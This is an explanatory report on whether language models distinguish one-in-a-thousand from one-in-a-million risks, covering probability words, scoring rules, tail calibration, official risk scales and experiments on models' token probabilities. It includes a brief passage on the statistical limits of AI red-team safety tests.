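# How well language models tell one-in-a-thousand risks from one-in-a-million risks

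## Small probabilities and how a model can state them

In ordinary speech, a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-a-million risk are both "very unlikely". Over ten million exposures, such as flights, vaccine doses or hours of running a machine, the first produces about 10,000 events and the second about 10. Risk analysts distinguish between the two. *Modeling Logical Interdependencies*, a study of human error in rule-governed work, treats a chance of error above one in a thousand as a sign of something beyond routine slips.

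People now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, for this kind of estimation. A language model has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it will readily give a probability for a flood or a failed launch. Experiments can test whether its answers preserve the thousandfold difference between one-in-a-thousand and one-in-a-million risks, though such small probabilities make the testing harder.

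A one-in-a-thousand risk is a thousand times as large as a one-in-a-million risk, a gap of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The ratio shows this gap more clearly than the difference, because 0.1% minus 0.0001% is just under a tenth of a percentage point, about the same as the difference between 50% and 50.1%. Odds, which divide the chance that an event happens by the chance that it does not, also show the gap. They are 1 to 999 for the larger risk and 1 to 999,999 for the smaller. For rare events, the odds and the probability are almost equal.

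### Four ways to read a probability from a model

A model can answer with a probability word or phrase, such as "unlikely" or "remote". A few dozen of these have to cover everything from impossible to certain, and "extremely unlikely" can describe either a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million risk.

A model can also write a number, such as "0.1%" or "1 in 1,000,000", which this report calls a stated probability. Numbers can be as precise as needed, but a model may not use that precision. For example, "less than 1%" is true of both a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-a-million risk, so it doesn't distinguish them.

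A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A researcher with access to these probabilities can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "yes". That probability may differ from the one the model states in writing. For example, a model might write "1%" when asked how likely an event is, but assign 20% to "yes" when asked whether it will happen.

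The last way a model can express a probability is through its choices. Suppose a model has to decide how much to pay for insurance against losing $1 million. The average loss is $1,000 if the risk is one in a thousand and $1 if it is one in a million. A model that would pay $500 in both cases is treating the two risks alike, even if it states different probabilities when asked. Choices are indirect evidence of the probability a model assigns, because they can also be distorted by scope insensitivity (a judgment that barely moves when the size of the risk does) or probability weighting (treating a known chance as larger or smaller than it is).

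The four may not agree, so a good result on stated probabilities does not show that a model will do well on words or choices, which need separate tests.

### Calibration and scores

The most familiar test of a forecaster is calibration. For example, it should rain on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show that a well-calibrated forecast can still tell us very little. They imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance of becoming pope. One in 100 does, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This forecast is much more useful, even though its calibration is worse.

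Good calibration can likewise hide a thousandfold difference in risk. If half of 10,000 questions have a true probability of one in 500 and the other half have a true probability of one in 500,000, a forecaster who answers "one in a thousand" to all of them predicts 10 events, and about 10 will happen. The forecaster's calibration is excellent, even though the answers don't distinguish the riskier questions from the safer ones.

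Scores do better because they grade each forecast separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If f is the forecast and q is the true probability, the average score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from chance alone and remains even when the forecast is perfect. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks models about simulated worlds, subtracts this term to get the excess Brier score, (f − q)².

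For rare events they use a different measure, excess bits:

KL(q‖f) = q log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the added loss from using f in place of q under the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Both measures are proper, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probability, but they penalize errors on probabilities near zero very differently.

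| True probability | Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | One in a thousand | 0.000001 | 0.0014 |
| One in a thousand | One in a million | 0.000001 | 0.0085 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

The Brier score penalizes confusing a one-in-a-thousand risk with a one-in-a-million risk, in either direction, a hundredth as much as being one percentage point off on a fair coin. The logarithmic score, measured in bits, penalizes both mistakes more than the coin error, and it penalizes calling a one-in-a-thousand risk one in a million about six times as much as the reverse. These penalties are still so small that they will be hard to see in an average over a mixed set of questions.

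Paleka and colleagues illustrate this problem with an imaginary test in which half the questions are coin flips and half are rare events, with "rare" meaning 5%. One forecaster has perfect foresight on every rare event and guesses on the coin flips, for an average Brier score of about 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events, meaning how often they happen, but does somewhat better on the coin flips and gets a better score of about 0.1. The imbalance grows at smaller probabilities. Perfect foresight about one-in-a-thousand events improves the average score on those questions by only 0.001, and for one-in-a-million events the gain is 0.000001. A low Brier score on rare events is therefore no sign of skill. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) makes the same point, noting that the score is low whenever the event is very rare.

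The Brier score can also rank a forecast of "impossible" above a sensible one. Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, compares forecasts of zero and one in 400 for an event whose true probability is one in a thousand. The forecast of zero scores better, even though it rules out something that does happen and one in 400 is a reasonable attempt at a small probability. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, give the general rule that when the true probability is below one half, zero scores better than any forecast more than twice the truth. If the true probability is one in a million, a forecaster gets a better expected score for ruling the event out than for putting it at three in a million.

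Jewson concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. The case is good for telling small risks apart, but the conclusion seems too strong for questions in the middle of the range. *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, by Merkle and Steyvers, supplies the mathematics behind it. Different decision-makers take precautions at different probability thresholds, and a proper score amounts to a choice of how much weight to give each threshold t. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so those between one in a million and one in a thousand get only about a thousandth of the total weight. The logarithmic score gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at one half, about 1,000 at one in a thousand and about a million at one in a million.

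The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score can change which forecasters look competent. Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events, and the rankings under the two scores had a correlation of only 0.15. The forecaster who ranked third under the Brier score ranked last under the logarithmic score because some of their extreme forecasts were wrong. The group was small and the events were ordinary news questions, not especially rare ones, so the exact correlation matters less than the finding that the two scores ranked the forecasters differently. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

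The logarithmic score gives a forecast of exactly zero an infinite penalty if the event occurs, and a single such forecast makes the average penalty infinite. Lee and colleagues avoid this by raising every forecast below 0.001 to 0.001 before scoring. This is reasonable for their purposes, but it gives forecasts of "one in a million" and "one in a thousand" the same score.

### How much evidence a small probability takes

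The worked numbers above assume that the true probability is known. Usually it isn't, so forecasts have to be scored against actual outcomes. Suppose one forecaster always gives one in a thousand and another always gives one in a million. Under the logarithmic score, the second forecaster gains about 0.0014 bits on the first in each trial without the event and loses about 10 bits when the event occurs, so it takes about 6,900 trials without the event to offset one occurrence.

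If an event doesn't occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. This standard rule of thumb comes from the chance of seeing no events in n trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ for an event with probability p. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Excluding a risk of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 such trials, and excluding one in a million takes about three million.

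Medical reviewers use the rule for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them not to read "zero events detected" as proof of safety, and to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. The rule gives only an upper bound on the risk. Three thousand observations without an event are to be expected whether the true risk is one in a million or one in a hundred thousand.

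Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests, in which testers send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies. A test with 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench set, can provide useful evidence about failures that occur once in a hundred tries, but little about those that occur once in a thousand. A result with no failures multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 0.001 rather than 0.0005 by 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. Kaur calculates that when one rate is again compared with half that rate, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, which is still fourteen times one in a million. The calculation covers fixed lists of roughly independent prompts. A tester with a method that provokes failures in unsafe models but seldom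 in safe ones could learn far more from each attempt.

Small probabilities are harder to measure for forecasting questions than in safety tests, because most forecasting questions resolve only once. Nobody can rerun next year to see how often a given bank fails. Researchers get around this by using simulators they can restart, or problems whose odds follow from arithmetic, such as lotteries and dice, where they can make a probability as small as they like. The 3/n rule still applies to simulators. Lee and colleagues replay each simulated situation 1,000 times, so the smallest nonzero probability they can record is one in a thousand, and an event that never appears in the replays could still have a probability of up to 0.003.

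### Calibration in the tails

Data on rare events is scarce, and good calibration on common events does not mean a forecaster is well calibrated on rare ones. Part of the problem is that analysts usually group forecasts into bins. If the lowest bin runs from 0% to 10%, it combines forecasts of one in a million and one in a thousand with forecasts of 8%. Whether the bin looks well calibrated then depends on a handful of events, nearly all of which come from forecasts near its upper end.

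Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that the choice of bins is only part of the problem. They study forecasts that give a whole distribution of possible values for a quantity such as rainfall, and they define calibration for the far end of that distribution. They check whether the quantity passes a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply and whether, when it does, it overshoots by the amounts the forecasts imply. A forecast has tail calibration if both hold as the threshold rises towards the largest possible value. Either check can succeed while the other fails. In one of their examples, the forecaster gets the frequency of extremes right on average but still underestimates their size.

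They find that ordinary calibration does not in general imply tail calibration. They also extend an earlier proof that no proper score can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail behaviour, and show that using several scores at once does not help. That result concerns the limit of ever more extreme values. For a yes-or-no question with a fixed small probability, the logarithmic score can distinguish the right probability from a wrong one, given enough trials.

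Judging forecasters only on the cases where the disaster happened rewards exaggerated forecasts. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. It compares a forecaster who makes the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who takes the same forecast and always adds a large fixed amount. Over all outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the other forecaster. Over only the outcomes above a cutoff that marks the top 5%, the extremist did better, with 1.61 against 2.12. The effect is stronger with yes-or-no questions, where the best policy, if only the disasters count, is to predict disaster with certainty every time.

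Courts and newspapers judge forecasters by single outcomes. After the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy killed 309 people, prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for failing to warn the public. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Serafini and colleagues note that the estimated probability of a magnitude 5.5 or larger earthquake near the site, in the days beforehand, was around one in a thousand. Such an estimate can be right even when a catastrophe follows, and testing it requires checking how often earthquakes occurred on all the other days with the same estimate.

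Lerch and colleagues advise grouping cases by the forecast rather than the outcome, or using proper scores that give more weight to extremes. With these scores, the extremist ranks last again. Lee and colleagues use a simulator, so they can instead choose rare-event questions by their true probability before any model makes a forecast. This keeps the many replays in which the event did not happen.

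## What models take probability words to mean

When a model calls a risk "unlikely", the reader has to guess the probability. Researchers ask models what number each such word stands for and compare the answers with those people have given in decades of surveys.

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) gathered average answers from 20 such surveys, covering 52 expressions. The respondents were mostly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers, and for most expressions the averages varied only modestly between studies. The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people. In a CIA survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, there was no satisfactory agreement on "possible" either, and the policy officers consistently gave the expressions lower probabilities than the analysts did.

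In Mosteller and Youtz's collection, "impossible" and "never" have the lowest averages, both 1%. That is ten times a one-in-a-thousand risk and 10,000 times a one-in-a-million risk. Presumably few people believe that impossible things happen 1% of the time, so the figure probably reflects loose answers and rounding. In a more recent online survey, the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, 85.8% of the 2,091 answers ended in 0 or 5. The middle half of the answers for "almost no chance" ranged from 1% to 5%.

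Adding "very" does little to distinguish one-in-a-thousand risks from one-in-a-million risks. Mosteller and Youtz found that a modifier such as "very" or "un-" roughly halves the distance between a word's meaning and the nearer end of the scale, so if "unlikely" means 16%, "very unlikely" means about 8%. A thousandfold reduction takes about ten halvings, so a phrase that meant one in a thousand would need about ten more uses of "very" to mean one in a million.

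### Nineteen models on a scale from 0 to 100

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compared 19 models' answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages. The models range from small ones that anyone can download, such as Mistral-7B (2023) and Llama3-8B (2024), to GPT-5.5 (2026). The researchers tested 11 expressions: "impossible" and "certain" at the ends, "possible" and "even chance" in the middle, three negative ones ("unlikely", "very unlikely" and "improbable") and four positive ones ("likely", "very likely", "probable" and "almost certain"). They asked each model ten times what probability each expression describes, as a whole number from 0 to 100. Some models had reversed the scale in early trials, so the researchers specified in the prompt that a higher number means a more likely event.

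The models put the words in the same order as people do. They placed "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly at 0, 50 and 100, with very little disagreement. They disagreed most about "possible", as people do. Their average for it was about 51, against about 37 for people.

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities given for opposite words sum to 100%. If "unlikely" means 20%, for example, "likely" should mean 80%. The sums fell short for both models and people, but the models came closer to 100%.

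| Pair of opposites | Models: sum minus 100 | People: sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −0.07 | −2 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.26 | −7 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.75 | −16 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.29 | −15 |

Part of this apparent improvement in consistency comes from a bias. The models gave higher numbers than people did to both the negative and the positive words, which brings the sum of each pair closer to 100. Judging by the table, the sum for "unlikely" and "likely" is about 11 points higher for the models than for people.

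The upward shift may be larger for negative words. With the plain prompt, it was about 2.1 points larger on average for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but the median difference was only 0.9 points and the result was of borderline statistical significance. When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation along with the number, the difference was no longer significant. They call the asymmetry suggestive rather than established. The general upward shift is better supported, since it appeared with both prompts and for both kinds of word.

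They warn that if a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may picture a smaller risk than the probability the model assigns to that word. The warning assumes that a model uses the same scale to choose words as to interpret them, which needs a separate test.

Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent, including for "very unlikely", but it also introduced some strange errors. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, sometimes put "impossible" near zero, sometimes at 50% for lack of context, and at least once at 90%. Another small model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it was estimating how often the prompt's text would appear in ordinary writing. A few answers like these would hide any real difference between two tiny risks.

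Even without such errors, the experiment could not show whether a model separates one in a thousand from one in a million. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first is 0.1 and the second is 0.0001. Both round to 0, which is also the answer for an impossible event. A model that reserved 0 for impossible events would have to answer 1 for both. The word list also limits the experiment, because it has nothing between "very unlikely" and "impossible".

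The size of the bias can't be extrapolated to rare events either. Two extra percentage points turn 20% into 22%, a difference that would change few decisions, but they would turn 0.1% into 2.1%, a 21-fold exaggeration. The data don't show whether the bias on very small probabilities stays constant in percentage points, shrinks in proportion to the probability or disappears.

### From a number to a word and back

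Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models choose words consistently with how they interpret them. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The error is the distance between the two numbers. If a model turns 10 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 20, the error is 10 points. They repeated this test 150 times with each model, five times for each of 30 randomly drawn numbers.

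A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average, so a useful model has to do better than that. A model that gives only a few different numbers can't avoid some error. If it has k evenly spaced answers, each one covers a stretch of the scale 100/k points wide, and the average distance to the middle of a stretch is a quarter of its width, or 25/k. GPT-5.5 gave 15 different numbers, so its minimum average error is about 1.7 points.

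Its actual error was 4.49 points, the lowest of the 19. GPT-5 followed with 4.63 and GPT-5.4 with 5.02. GPT-5.4 used only nine different numbers, but it came closest to the minimum error for its own set. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.02 and 6.63. At the other end, Qwen-14B, GPT-5.4-nano, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had errors between 26.31 and 27.71 points, all worse than always answering 50.

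A model can score poorly without answering at random. If it reads the scale backwards, it can turn 10 into 90, an error of 80 points, but its answer still depends on the starting number. To test for randomness, the researchers shuffled the pairing of each model's starting and final numbers 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled pairs did as well as the real ones. Mistral-7B's shuffled pairs did so about a tenth of the time, so its answers could be due to chance. The evidence for Llama3-8B was borderline, while the answers of Qwen-14B and GPT-5.4-nano clearly had some connection to the starting number.

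Model size seems to matter more than release date. Within the GPT-5 family, the error rises from 4.63 for the full-size GPT-5 to 8.98 for GPT-5.4-mini and 26.77 for GPT-5.4-nano, while the full-size versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 all stay between 4.49 and 7.15. Google's larger Gemma4 model also has a lower error than the smaller one, at 7.61 compared with 20.69. Each family includes only a few models, so this is only a tendency.

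For ordinary probabilities, then, the better models use words coherently. For rare events, the test has the same weakness as the Brier score, because it measures errors in percentage points. Suppose a model describes a one-in-a-thousand risk as "extremely unlikely" and then translates that phrase as 2%. The error is 1.9 points, which is smaller than GPT-5.5's average, although 2% is 20 times the original risk. If the model does the same with a one-in-a-million risk, the error is still only about 2 points, but 2% is 20,000 times the original risk.

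A test for rare events would start from probabilities such as 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 and measure error in factors of ten. Research on people also lacks such a test. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz asked people which expressions suited a given probability, but only for multiples of 5% from 5% to 95%.

### Words in sentences

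The topic of a sentence can change how a model interprets a probability word in it. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, placed 17 expressions in short statements such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked models how likely the event was. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama 2 models and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0, all released by 2023, and compared the answers with those of the 123 people in the Illinois survey.

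In the study, published in *npj Complexity* in 2026, GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of the 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough* (Ballon), an article from the researchers' institute, gives the study's count as 13 of 17. GPT-4's median answer differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". There was no significant difference for "almost certain", "highly likely" or "about even". *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% while a human reader takes it to mean about 65%.

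Ballon also reports that people and models agree closely at the extremes, including on "almost no chance". That agreement is too coarse to tell us much about very small risks. When Tang and colleagues compared whole distributions of answers, they sorted them into bins five points wide, and the lowest bin ran from 0 to 5%. Their English prompts asked for a decimal between 0 and 1 without limiting the digits, so a model could have answered 0.001. But none of the 17 expressions suggests a lower probability than "almost no chance", so the models had little reason to go that low. The Chinese prompts asked for two decimal places, so the smallest possible answer above zero was 1%.

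Switching to Chinese changed some answers a great deal. The median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both GPT models, while the median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. The larger shifts suggest a problem with translation more than with probability, because the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which implies that something is likely.

The researchers also tried sentences about "he" or "she". The GPT models' answers then varied less from sentence to sentence, and for some expressions, including "highly unlikely", they were all the same. Kejriwal's article describes this as an effect of changing "he" to "she", but the preprint reports almost no difference between the two pronouns, and Ballon likewise attributes the effect to the presence of either one. The pronouns may not be the cause, because the subject matter also changed. The sentences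 with "he" and "she" describe routines, such as waking at 6 a.m. or taking the bus to work, while the neutral ones are about things like rocket launches, film festivals and military airfields. That difference alone could have made the answers more uniform.

A second experiment showed GPT-4 a set of 20 measurements, such as the heights of 20 specimens, and asked it to pick the phrase that best described the chance that the next one would fall in a given range. Its choices were better than random on all four measures of consistency. It scored nearly perfectly on one of them, but only because it kept choosing the same phrase as the probability changed. It scored much lower on a stricter measure that did not reward this. Asking the model to reason step by step helped little. Twenty measurements are also too few to establish that a risk is rare, since by the 3/n rule an outcome that never appears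 among them may still have a probability of up to about 15%.

When a model reads a statement about an event and is then asked how likely the event is, its answer can mix the meaning of the probability word with the model's own estimate of the event's likelihood. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, separated the two by asking what the speaker believes. For example, if Sonia believes it is unlikely to rain today, how likely does Sonia think rain is? They tested 14 expressions on 94 people and ten models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3, and recorded the answers in steps of five points.

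The first test used statements nobody could check, such as one about how many pets someone's boss has. An answer's score was the percentage of people who had chosen the same number for that expression. Always choosing the most popular number would score 27.6. Individual people averaged 17.6, while GPT-4 scored 24.4 and Gemini 25.4. Seven of the ten models agreed with the group significantly better than a typical person did, partly because people differ in what they mean by a word, while the models' answers vary less and cluster near the most popular choice.

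The researchers then used statements that were plainly true or false, such as claims about capital cities. The speaker's words were the same in both cases, so the answers should have been too. The six best models' answers averaged 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger gap than people showed. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. In a check with 400 further statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed significant gaps, ranging from about 6 to 17 points.

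The effect also appeared in ordinary writing. In June 2024, Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two imaginary studies in which scientists called their finding "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but mentioned only a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. Many readers would prefer the second headline to a more literal one, but neither accurately reflects how sure the scientists were.

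A model that summarizes risk assessments could make the same mistake. If an engineer calls a failure "possible" but the model already considers it very unlikely, the summary may play down the engineer's concern. However, the experiment used trivia statements, and the answers came in steps of 5%, so the size of the effect on a rare hazard is unknown.

### Official scales

Some institutions avoid the guesswork by defining their words. In its 2009 guideline on product information for medicines, the European Commission sets five frequency labels for side effects:

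- very common: at least 1 in 10
- common: at least 1 in 100 but less than 1 in 10
- uncommon: at least 1 in 1,000 but less than 1 in 100
- rare: at least 1 in 10,000 but less than 1 in 1,000
- very rare: less than 1 in 10,000

Each boundary is a tenth of the one before, so the labels reflect ratios between risks and separate small risks as finely as large ones. A side effect that strikes exactly one patient in a thousand is "uncommon", and one that strikes one in a million is "very rare", two labels further down. That is the lowest label, so it also covers a risk of one in 20,000. Under the guideline, companies should use the category with the highest frequency when their data sources disagree, unless a better method gives a clearly more valid estimate.

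The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its own probability terms. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out a common treatment of uncertainty for the panel's authors in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. On the panel's scale, which the website GreenFacts reproduces, "unlikely" means 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10%, "extremely unlikely" 0–5% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. Every range starts at zero, so a one-in-a-thousand event and a one-in-a-million event both fit all four terms, including the strongest.

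The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) require American intelligence analysts to express likelihood with one of two fixed sets of terms. The lowest band, "almost no chance" or "remote", covers 1% to 5%, so analysts have no term for smaller risks. If an analyst calls a one-in-a-million event "remote", a reader who knows the scale may assume it is at least 10,000 times more likely than it is.

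| Scale | Term for one in a thousand | Term for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| European medicine labels | Uncommon | Very rare |
| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely |
| US intelligence | None | None |

The climate and intelligence scales suit their usual subjects, where evidence seldom supports a distinction between 0.1% and 0.0001%. Drug regulators can make finer distinctions because millions of people may take the same medicine. The scale a model uses determines whether its words can distinguish risks that differ a thousandfold, and a model that followed the American standards perfectly would have no word for either risk.

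None of these studies asked a model to apply the European labels or turn them back into frequencies. In the closest study, *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and 50 students to imagine being a doctor telling a patient how likely a drug is to cause a headache, or a financial consultant describing the chance that investments will rise. Both then gave the probability they took each of 23 phrases to mean, including "very rare", "almost never" and "low risk".

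GPT-4's answers were closer to the students' answers than the median student's were, but they still differed systematically. In the medical version, a fitted line, which Maloney and colleagues use only as a summary, puts the median student at about 11% where GPT-4 answers zero. GPT-4's answer for "low risk" also changed with the subject, from 10% for the headache to 85% for the investments, because it interpreted a low-risk investment as one that would probably gain value. The researchers analyzed only one run of each version. In the medical run, GPT-4 also gave the odd answer of 95% for "not certain", which did not recur when they repeated that version four times.

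This experiment cannot replace a test of the European medicine labels, because every answer had to be a multiple of 5%. On those labels, "very rare" means less than 0.01%. The smallest answer above zero was 500 times that limit, so the closest GPT-4 and the students could get to the official meaning was 0%, which would mean the side effect never happens.

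## Token probabilities when the odds are known

A model may represent a thousandfold difference in risk internally even if the difference doesn't show in its words or rounded percentages. Token probabilities are the obvious place to look for it, since they aren't limited to a few phrases or whole percentages and can be extremely small. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) lists tokens with about a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing when the small model GPT-2 adds ten tokens to "Once upon a time".

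Suppose a prompt describes a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and ends with "The coin landed on". The model gives each token a score, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The odds between two tokens are e (about 2.718) raised to the difference between their scores. A calibrated model would give "heads" 70% and "tails" 30%, which requires a score difference of about 0.85. Odds of 1 to 999 require a difference of about 6.9, and odds of 1 to 999,999 require about 13.8. Both are well within the range a model can produce.

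Researchers usually add the probabilities of variants of the same answer, such as "heads" and "Heads", and multiply the token probabilities when an answer takes several tokens. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes the probability of a phrase from a probability that the model prints.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the probability a good model should give "heads" depends on its task. A model continuing a story should give it 70%, to match how often such tosses come up heads. But a chatbot that has to predict the toss does best by always answering "heads", which is right 70% of the time. Mixing its answers 70 to 30 would be right only 58% of the time. Similarly, if someone asks whether a dam will fail this year, the best one-word answer is "no" whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. A model trained to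 give the best answer could therefore put almost no probability on "yes" in both cases and still be able to tell the two risks apart.

### Marbles, dice and cards

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) reduced this ambiguity by telling chat models to match their probabilities to the numbers in the prompt. In most of their problems, someone draws a marble blindly from a bag containing stated numbers of two colours, and the model has to supply the colour drawn. In others, lightning strikes one of 17 spruces and 99 cedars, or a number is picked at random from a short range. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, when the correct probability is just over 50%.

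Each of the 12 models' scores was the distance between its probabilities and the right ones, where 0 is a perfect match. On the marble problems, GPT-4o scored 0.40 and the best chat model, GPT-3.5, scored 0.30. A baseline that chose its probabilities at random scored 0.27, better than every model. A rule that always put 70% on the more common colour, however many marbles there were of each, scored 0.15.

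The main fault was putting too much probability on one option, which seems to result from training models to follow instructions. Models without that training spread their probability more widely, but on the marble problems they put only 30% to 54% of it on the two colours, which makes their answers hard to interpret.

The choice and order of the colour words also distorted the probabilities. When a prompt named purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 combinations of marble counts. When white came first, the model tended to favour whichever colour had more marbles.

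Lovering and colleagues also compared how often the two numbers in a problem appear in a large collection of text. When the gap in frequency was bigger, the GPT models were better calibrated and models without instruction training were worse calibrated. The researchers conclude that number frequency affects calibration. Another explanation is that small numbers are more common in text, so pairs with a large gap in frequency often have lopsided odds. Lopsided odds reduce the error of a model that puts all its probability on the more common colour and increase the error of one that stays near 50–50.

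In each marble problem, the counts of the two colours came from the same range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 or 100 to 999), so the rarer colour had at least about a one-in-11 chance. Like the Brier score, the distance measure would barely change with errors on rarer events.

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) tested smaller probabilities. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten tasks, such as rolling a die or throwing a dart at a map, and recorded the probability each model assigned to the answer it chose. The table shows averages over five runs for prompts that specified a fair coin or die, or a random choice.

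| Task | True probability | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 50% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Roll a die | 16.7% | 92.4% | 59.3% |
| Pick a playing card | 1.9% | 13% | 99.4% |
| Hit a country with a dart | 0.4% | 19% | 60% |
| Pick a month and day | 0.27% | 2.8% | 60% |

The smallest true probability is one in 366, for the month and day. Toney-Wails and Wails call GPT-4.1's result on that task nearly perfect because it is less than three percentage points too high, but it is about ten times the true probability.

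Toney-Wails and Wails also collected the 20 most likely tokens at each step, the most that the companies running the models reveal, and used them to calculate entropy, a measure of how widely each model spread its probability. The entropy was off by more than 30% in every task. But the paper gives individual probabilities only for the chosen answers, which tend to be the most likely, and an option with a one-in-a-million chance would usually fall outside the top 20.

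Both models could describe the correct odds in writing, so here the stated probabilities kept information that the token probabilities lost. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports the same mismatch for a coin with a 70% chance of heads. The model repeats the figure correctly, but its token probabilities don't match it. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) calls this a "knowing-doing gap".

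The gap also appears when researchers count answers instead of reading token probabilities. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability. The models almost never answered "1" when the target was below 50% and nearly always did when it was above. With a target of 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in two of 100 tries. If a model answers "1" only 2% of the time when the target is 45%, its answers are unlikely to differ between targets of 0.1% and 0.0001%, and 100 tries would be too few to detect a difference.

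In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to draw random numbers from specified distributions. The training reduced the mismatch between the models' token probabilities and the target distributions, measured by KL divergence, about tenfold, although some models became worse at arithmetic. The training targets cut off the far ends of unbounded distributions, so the experiment can't show whether the models learned the probabilities of extreme values.

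### Models that return probabilities directly

Some newer models give probabilities instead of text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) calls them typed decision models. The user supplies a question and a list of options, and the model gives each option a probability in a single pass. The developer of one such model, Jev, promises that the model's probabilities are calibrated.

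*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tested Jev and SemIf, an open-source model, on Sys1Cal-v1, a set of 365 questions based on 92 problems with exactly known probabilities. Some questions include the probability, while others give counts or require Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Jev's average error was about 8 percentage points when it gave a yes-or-no probability, 11 when it used a ten-level scale from "completely false" to "completely true", and 24 when it chose between "true" and "false". SemIf was off by 37 points in the true-or-false format.

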